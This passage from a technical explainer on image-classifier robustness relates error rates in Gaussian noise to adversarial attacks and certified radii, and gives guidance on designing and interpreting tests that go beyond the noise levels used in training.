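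Yang and colleagues also tested their method on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. Across six networks, the standard overlap score rose by an average of 4.1 points on artificially damaged pictures. On real pictures taken in fog, rain, snow or at night, the same six gained an average of 0.9 points, and two got slightly worse. Robustness to one artificial kind of damage thus carries over more easily to another artificial kind than to real bad weather.

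### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Adversarial robustness depends on the distance from a picture to the nearest error, the closest altered version that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise determines this distance exactly. The boundary between two classes is then flat, and everything beyond it is an error. Let the clean picture be a distance d from the boundary. As in the case of two images, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, so the error rate is

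μ = Φ(−d/σ).

Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Ford and colleagues work through the case of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a length of about 5.54. A classifier that withstands 99% of random changes of that length can therefore fail under a deliberate change less than a twentieth as long, because random noise spreads over 3,072 directions while an attacker can put the whole change into the direction of the nearest error.

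For a linear classifier, a test in stronger noise adds no information about robustness beyond an accurate test in weaker noise. If the boundary is 0.23 away from the input, the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, 12% at 0.2 and 28% at 0.4, but an attacker needs to change the input by 0.23 in every case. Any one of these error rates, measured accurately, is enough to calculate the distance and the other two rates.

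Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network's error rate was 1%, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. Most pictures fell close to the line the formula predicts. Noise training increased the tolerable noise more than the distance to the nearest error, while adversarial training did the reverse.

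The formula can still be far off for individual pictures. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the picture "indri" (a kind of lemur). A low rate of one kind of error in random noise is therefore weak evidence of how close other kinds of error may be.

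### One formula with three meanings

The expression −σΦ⁻¹(μ) also appears in two theorems that hold for any classifier. It equals σΦ⁻¹(p) with p = 1 − μ, which is the guaranteed (or "certified") radius of randomized smoothing.

| Result | Applies to | Meaning of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space formula | A linear classifier on a clean picture | The nearest error is exactly this far away |
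| Isoperimetric bound | Any classifier on noisy copies of a picture | Half of the copies have an error at most this far away |
| Certified radius | A majority vote around a clean picture | No shorter change can alter the vote |

Among all error regions that contain a given share μ of the noisy copies, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the fewest other copies within any given distance of it. This is the isoperimetric bound, and it implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) when μ is below one half, and zero otherwise. Ford and colleagues trained and tested one CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.1, and about 40% of test pictures had an error rate of at least 0.1%. For each of those pictures, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.31 of an error.

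This bound shows that when errors in noise are frequent, many noisy pictures are close to an error, but rare errors do not prove that the nearest one is far away. Suppose that the only errors around a clean CIFAR-10 picture fill a ball of radius 0.05 whose centre is 0.1 from the picture. Noise of σ = 0.1 moves the picture a distance of about 5.54, so essentially no noisy copy lands in the ball and the measured error rate is zero. An attacker who knows where the ball is can still cause an error with a change of only 0.05. Even a high error rate does not prove that the clean picture has an error nearby, because the bound concerns the noisy copies.

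Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies that Cohen and colleagues use, does give a guarantee for the clean picture. Suppose that the network gives the winning label to a share p of the copies, and an attacker then moves the picture by a distance r. The label loses the most support if the copies that received it fill a half-space directly opposite the direction of the move. Its share then falls to

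Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No other arrangement of the labels can do worse, so the guarantee holds for any network.

Here, success in stronger noise is useful because it can give a larger certified radius. If a network labels 99% of copies correctly at σ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.23. If the same network still labels 90% correctly at σ = 0.4, voting at that level gives a radius of 0.51, although a network trained at that level would usually do better. The guarantee covers only the vote, so a much smaller attack may still change the network's single answer to the unaltered picture. The vote itself may also be wrong, since the theorem guarantees only that it stays the same for changes within the radius. Fog or a small rotation can easily change a picture by more than that, even when the picture remains easy to recognise.

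### Noise-trained networks under attack

Direct tests confirm that noise training gives a little protection against attacks. Rusak and colleagues attacked three 50-layer residual networks by making very small changes to their inputs.

| Training | No attack | Change of length 0.12 | Change of 0.001 per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
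| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

The noise-trained network scored 8 to 10 points higher than the ordinary one. But a change of length 0.12 lowered its accuracy by 26 points, even though its training noise was more than a thousand times as long. A change of 0.001 on the 0 to 1 scale, about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, left the network with 28.1% accuracy. Adversarial training protected far better against changes of this size but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 15 points.

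Protection against attacks doesn't reliably carry over to noise or other damage either. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise from 59.3% to 82.8%. But on ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered one network's accuracy from 29.3% to 20.5% on Gaussian noise and from 45.8% to 5.8% on fog. In a second, larger network, accuracy barely changed on Gaussian noise but fell from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog.

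Ford and colleagues nevertheless suggest using noise to check claimed defences. They tested several published methods that had seemed to stop attacks only because they hid the information that attack programs use to find errors. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing them in noise would have given an early reason for suspicion.

A defence for MNIST digits shows that this check can also mislead. The defended network resists small changes to each pixel, but it did worse than an ordinary network in three of Ford and colleagues' four tests with random damage.

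| Test on MNIST | Ordinary network | Network trained against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, probability 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Noise along the 100 main directions of variation | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random bending of the digit | 89.5% | 93.2% |

This appears to happen because the network learned to apply a threshold to each pixel. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can treat every value below 0.5, say, as black and every value above it as white. A deliberate change of up to 0.3 per pixel then has no effect on pure black or white pixels. Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 has no such limit, and it pushes a black pixel above 0.5 with a probability of Φ(−0.5/0.3), or about 5%. If all 784 pixels were black or white, around 37 would cross the threshold and be read as the opposite color.

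The link between noise and attacks does not hold for this network because its errors are not arranged like a half-space. The network is safe inside a small box around each picture and vulnerable outside it. Noise moves the picture far outside the box, so the noise test measures the network's behavior in a region that a small attack never reaches.

### What an extrapolation result supports

A good score at an untrained noise level is direct evidence about that level and that type of noise. The classifier is likely to be accurate at levels between the training range and the test level too, but the score can't be used to predict accuracy in stronger noise, because accuracy may start to fall steeply just above the test level.

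The result is better at predicting which network will tolerate more noise of a similar kind than at predicting the level at which each will fail. If one network tolerates twice as much Gaussian noise as another, it will probably also tolerate more shot or uniform noise. But the exact level at which it fails can change a great deal with the noise distribution, as the learned worst-case noise shows.

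For blur, fog or low contrast, even the direction of the effect is uncertain, so each kind of damage needs its own test. Two networks with the same score in strong noise can differ widely on other kinds of damage if they succeed for different reasons. Removing the additive constants, for instance, can protect a network against changes in overall contrast but probably not against blur. A network that extrapolates because it relies on coarse shapes may do well on pixelated pictures and badly in fog.

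Failure in noise is better evidence about a classifier's robustness to deliberate attacks than success is. Frequent errors prove, for any network design, that many noisy pictures have a misclassified picture close by. But a low error rate does not rule out a misclassified picture right next to the clean one. Only an attack designed for the particular network, or a certificate such as the one from smoothing, can show whether there is one.

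## How should a test beyond the training range be designed and read?

An extrapolation test plots accuracy against σ, and accuracy nearly always falls as σ increases. To interpret the fall, the tester needs four reference scores: those of a matched model, a model trained only on clean images, blind guessing, and people (or other evidence that the noisy images are still recognisable). The tester also has to check for measurement faults, because several common ones grow with σ and look just like a failure to extrapolate.

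### The reference scores

The matched model, a network of the same design trained on the test noise, shows how much of the drop in accuracy would remain even with that training. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, illustrates the need for this control. Suppose a network learns to find wheat heads in European fields and then does worse in North American ones. If the North American wheat is more densely planted, the task would be harder even for a network trained there, so the drop in accuracy overstates the harm done by training on a different continent.

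*WILDS* had too little labelled data from the test regions to train networks on those regions alone, so where possible it trained them on a mixture of data from the training and test regions. A network trained this way may do slightly worse on the test regions than one trained only on them, because it has to fit both. Noise tests avoid this data shortage because the tester can add noise of any strength to the training images. The matched model can use the same images and network design as the model under test, but it needs its own tuning and perhaps a longer training run, because heavy noise slows learning.

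Comparing the noise-trained model with one trained only on clean images shows what the noise training achieved. If the clean-trained model scores as well at the test noise level, the noise training made no difference there.

Chance accuracy is one divided by the number of classes only if the classes are equally common. Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026), in *The Vote Hides the Failure*, tested two programs that detect heart murmurs in sound recordings. Of the 942 patients, 73.8% had no murmur, so a program that always answered "absent" would be right 73.8% of the time. In white noise as strong as the heart sounds, one program scored 80.9% and the other 21.2%. The higher score is 48 points above one in three but only 7 points above always answering "absent".

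The human reference has to use the same categories as the network. People can't choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, so Shen and colleagues grouped the networks' outputs into the 16 categories that people used. They also found no significant difference between human accuracy curves for Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise when the images looked equally degraded, so a tester can reuse one human curve for all four. The networks, however, reacted differently to heavy Gaussian and heavy uniform noise, so each noise type needs its own matched model.

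Each score also needs repeated measurements. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet with identical settings. The standard deviation of their underlying accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary test images and 0.257 on a set of sketches. Accuracy on the other two shifted test sets also varied at least six times as much as on the ordinary one. None of these sets contained added noise, but a one-point difference between two single training runs may likewise be luck when the test data are far from the training data. The noise patterns add some variation too, and Ford and colleagues ran ten trials for each point on their noise curves.

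### Splitting the fall

Let A(0) be the accuracy of the model under test on clean images, A(σ) its accuracy at the test level, and M(σ) the matched model's accuracy at that level. The fall then splits into two parts:

A(0) − A(σ) = [M(σ) − A(σ)] + [A(0) − M(σ)].

The first part is the shortfall from extrapolating, and the second is the loss shared with the matched model.

Suppose an ImageNet model scores 74.2% on clean images and 40% at σ = 0.8, a level beyond its training range, while the matched model scores 54.0% at that level, as Ford and colleagues' network did. Of the first model's 34.2-point fall, 14.0 points are its shortfall against the matched model, and the other 20.2 are shared by both. The uncertainty about the pixel scale of Ford and colleagues' result doesn't affect this split, because both models are tested on the same noise.

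If a clean-trained model scored 10% at σ = 0.8, noise training would have gained 30 of the 44 points between the clean-trained and matched models. If the clean-trained model also scored 40%, the gain would be zero, but the split would be the same.

The 14.0-point shortfall is avoidable, since the matched model does not lose those points. Some of the 20.2-point shared part may be avoidable too, because the matched model is not the best possible classifier. If someone later trained a network that scored 60% at this level, the shortfall would grow to 20.0 points and the shared part would shrink to 14.2, even though the model under test had not changed. The shared part therefore doesn't measure how much class information the noise removed.

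It also depends on which model's clean accuracy the fall is measured from. The matched model scores 72.4% on clean images, so its accuracy falls by 18.4 points rather than 20.2. The other 1.8 points come from the tested model's higher clean accuracy.

The shortfall can be negative, as in the tests with artificial rain, where networks trained on milder rain beat those trained on the heaviest. A negative shortfall means the matched model is a poor reference, so the tester should check that the model's training noise resembles the test noise and then retrain it.

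### Faults that grow with the noise

Clipping changes the type of noise as σ rises. The table shows this effect for a mid-grey pixel (0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale).

| σ before clipping | Share of values at pure black or white | Standard deviation after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 21% | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 53% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.47 |

At σ = 0.8, more than half the values are clipped to pure black or white, so the noise looks more like black-and-white speckle than Gaussian noise. Clipping also lowers the picture's contrast, shrinking small brightness differences around mid-grey to 47% of their size on average. The noise shrinks to about half its nominal strength, so the ratio between the two changes little. But a network trained at σ = 0.1 still has to deal with a new type of noise and lower contrast as well as more noise. The matched model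 trained on clipped images, so the split counts the effects of all three changes as a shortfall from extrapolating.

Reducing the contrast to 20% before adding noise, as Subramanian and colleagues did, avoids most clipping. If the pixel values then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, noise of σ = 0.16 is as strong relative to the picture as σ = 0.8 at full contrast, but it pushes fewer than 1% of values past the limits. However, they checked the effect of low contrast only on people. Noise-trained networks can be very sensitive to contrast, so every network in such a test should also be trained at the reduced contrast. If no person has to view the images, giving the network the unclipped values is simpler.

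Saving noisy images as JPEG files can lower accuracy more than the noise itself does. On the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, Ford and colleagues found that compression reduced the accuracy of their noise-trained network from 57% to 10%. Averaged over all five noise levels, compression reduced that network's accuracy from 67.5% to 40.3%, but a clean-trained network's only from 40.3% to 36.6%, so the benefit of noise training shrank from 27 points to less than 4. The noise-trained network's loss was largest at the heaviest noise, where an extrapolation test is most likely to be run. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which makes up much of the noise, so compressed noise is no longer independent from pixel to pixel. Adding the noise in memory or using a lossless file format solves the problem.

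Badly scaled noise can also make a robust model look fragile. In one test, Ladislaus and colleagues replaced a small share of the values in each heart recording with spikes. When they first scaled the spikes to the full range of the signal, accuracy collapsed with only 1% of the values affected. They traced the collapse to the size of the spikes, then limited the spikes to three times the signal's local standard deviation.

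Processing between adding the noise and running the network can also change the noise's strength. The two heart-murmur programs filter and rescale recordings differently. One raised the signal-to-noise ratio by 5 to 12 decibels, and the other lowered it by 4 to 9. At the same nominal noise level, the noise reaching the second program's network was therefore roughly 3 to 11 times as strong, relative to the signal, as the noise reaching the first's. Because of this, Ladislaus and colleagues do not attribute the difference between the programs' accuracies, 80.9% and 21.2%, to the networks themselves.

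The same thing can happen with images, because resizing averages neighbouring pixels and so weakens the noise. To check, the tester can run a clean image and its noisy version through all the processing steps, subtract one result from the other, and measure the standard deviation of the difference. The tester should compare this with the contrast of the processed clean image, since some steps rescale both the noise and the contrast.

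### Averages over severities

ImageNet-C popularised the practice of giving each network one score per type of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, add up a network's error rates at five severities and divide the total by AlexNet's total:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

The division makes different types of damage comparable, but the sum doesn't show where a network fails. A network that scores 70, 65, 60, 55 and 50% at the five levels gets the same result as one that scores 75, 75, 75, 70 and 5%. Only the second breaks down, at the fifth level, and an extrapolation test is meant to find that point.

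Real scores show the same problem. When Ford and colleagues lowered the contrast of ImageNet pictures, their noise-trained network was on average 6.2 points less accurate than the clean-trained one. The gap was 1.7 points at the mildest level, 13.4 at the fourth and 6.9 at the severest. It narrowed at the severest level only because both networks were failing, with accuracies of 9.7% for the clean-trained network and 2.8% for the noise-trained one. Adding even more severe levels would have made the two look more alike.

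Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, propose a measure that reveals failures an average error can hide. They tested networks that estimate a quantity such as heart rate from several sensors, and damaged one sensor at a time in ten ways at 20 severities. Their "baseline crossing severity" is the lowest severity at which any kind of damage to any sensor makes the network no better than always predicting the training average. On the heart-rate data, one network's average error under damage was only 10% higher than its error on clean data, yet it crossed the baseline at the mildest severity tested. A network that is weak on clean data is already close to the baseline, so its clean score should be reported alongside this measure. For a classifier in noise, the equivalent is the lowest σ at which its accuracy is no better than chance.

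The choice of noise levels can change which network appears best. Shen and colleagues measured how much visible information each noisy picture had lost, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C covers only 43.6% of this scale and almost none of its lower half. One network beat another on ImageNet-C but did worse on average over the whole scale.

For an extrapolation test, it makes sense to plot accuracy at every noise level, starting inside the training range. Accuracy can drop steeply within one doubling of σ, so the levels above the training range should be less than a factor of two apart.

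Testers should not force the accuracy curve to fall as noise increases. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of vision-language models, found that accuracy often did not decline steadily as damage became visibly worse. With one kind of blur, the mildest setting did the most harm. For Gaussian noise without clipping, however, the best possible classifier's accuracy cannot rise with σ. If a network's accuracy rises at noise levels beyond its training range, the tester should therefore look for a fault before treating the rise as a success.

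### Ratios near chance

Many papers divide accuracy under damage by accuracy on clean images and call the result relative robustness. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Robust Onion* for object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. They warn that the detectors risk making essentially random predictions at the two highest of the five damage severities tested. When predictions are close to random, the ratio is a poor measure of how well a detector resists damage.

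The ratio can even reward a model for being bad to begin with. Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *LR0.FM*, tested a model that identified 2.7% of aircraft types at full resolution and 1% in tiny images, where random guessing also scores 1%. Its relative robustness was 37%, among the highest in the comparison. They correct for this by multiplying the ratio by

1 − exp(−200·E²),

where E is the clean accuracy minus chance accuracy, both written as fractions. For the aircraft model, E is 0.017 and the corrected robustness is about 2%.

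This correction isn't enough for a noise test, because it depends only on clean accuracy. A ten-class model that scores 95% on clean images and 10% in heavy noise performs at chance in the noise, but its robustness is still 10.5%. Subtracting chance accuracy from both scores before dividing gives zero for this model and for the aircraft model. For the ImageNet example, it gives (40 − 0.1)/(74.2 − 0.1), or 54%. If clean accuracy is close to chance, the small denominator makes the ratio unreliable, so the original accuracies should be reported too.

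Guessing also makes some wrong answers right. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that as damage became more severe, some answers that had been wrong on clean images moved towards the correct option. The paper attributes this to unstable predictions, not to robustness. If a model answers 40% of four-option questions correctly on clean images and then guesses at random in heavy noise, 15% of its answers change from wrong to right (a quarter of the 60% that were wrong). Counting the answers that change in each direction shows these gains, whereas overall accuracy shows only the net loss.

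### Confidence alongside accuracy

Accuracy doesn't show whether a user would have had any warning of an error. In one example from Ford and colleagues, a network labelled a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence. After JPEG compression, it labelled the same picture "submarine" with 52% confidence. A system that passed low-confidence predictions to a person could have caught the "submarine" error, but not an error made with 99% confidence.

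The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the tester groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by group size. The example ImageNet model's 40% accuracy at σ = 0.8 would be far less dangerous if its average confidence were 45% rather than 90%. Training with softened labels can make a model too cautious, which also counts as a calibration error.

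Good calibration is not enough, because a model that gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated but useless. *BRUCE* (2026), a test of vision-language models on scientific questions, combines the loss of accuracy, the change in calibration error, the loss of variety in the answers, and how serious the failures are into one score. It measures variety from the answers, so it can detect a model that gives one answer to almost every noisy picture, even if the model reports no confidence. In that case, the score averages the three measures other than calibration instead of assuming that calibration was unaffected.

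### Where to stop

The split suggests stopping the test where the matched model does only slightly better than chance. Unless the model under test does worse than chance, its shortfall can't be larger than the matched model's lead over chance. When that lead is small, even a model that recognises nothing seems to fall only slightly short.

A reasonable rule is to stop counting errors as failures once the matched model's lead over chance falls below a tenth of its lead on clean images. In the ImageNet example, the matched model leads chance by 72.3 points on clean images and by 53.9 at σ = 0.8. It retains about 75% of its lead, so errors at this level still count as failures. They would stop counting once the matched model's accuracy fell below about 7%. On CIFAR-10, Khilar's network retains about a third of its lead at σ = 2 on the 0 to 1 scale. The tenth is a convention, and a tester could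 choose another fraction, preferably before seeing the results. If people outperform the matched model, their accuracy should set the limit instead.

The human threshold should still be marked on the curve, because errors at noise levels below it clearly count against a network. Shen and colleagues found that people's accuracy falls slowly up to a turning point and much faster beyond it. For noise, the turning point came when about 80% of the visible information was gone. In Gaussian noise heavier than that, the three best networks in the study were slightly more accurate than people.

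A tester who must rule out even the unluckiest noise pattern can use the much stricter cap of Siedel and colleagues instead.

Results above the stopping point can still be useful. A tester can check whether the model's confidence falls towards the share of images in each class, as it should. The model's answers also show whether it is biased towards one class, as the noise-trained VGG-19 was towards "hare".

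If a model clearly beats chance above the stopping point, where the matched model can't, it may have found class information that the matched model missed, or the test may be leaking the answers. To check for a leak, the tester can replace every picture with plain mid-grey, add the noise as before and keep the labels. If accuracy stays above chance, something other than the picture is revealing the class, such as a noise pattern that the program reuses for all images of one class. If accuracy drops to chance, and the test images were not in the training set, the original success is probably real. The new model then becomes the reference, and the range can extend to higher noise.
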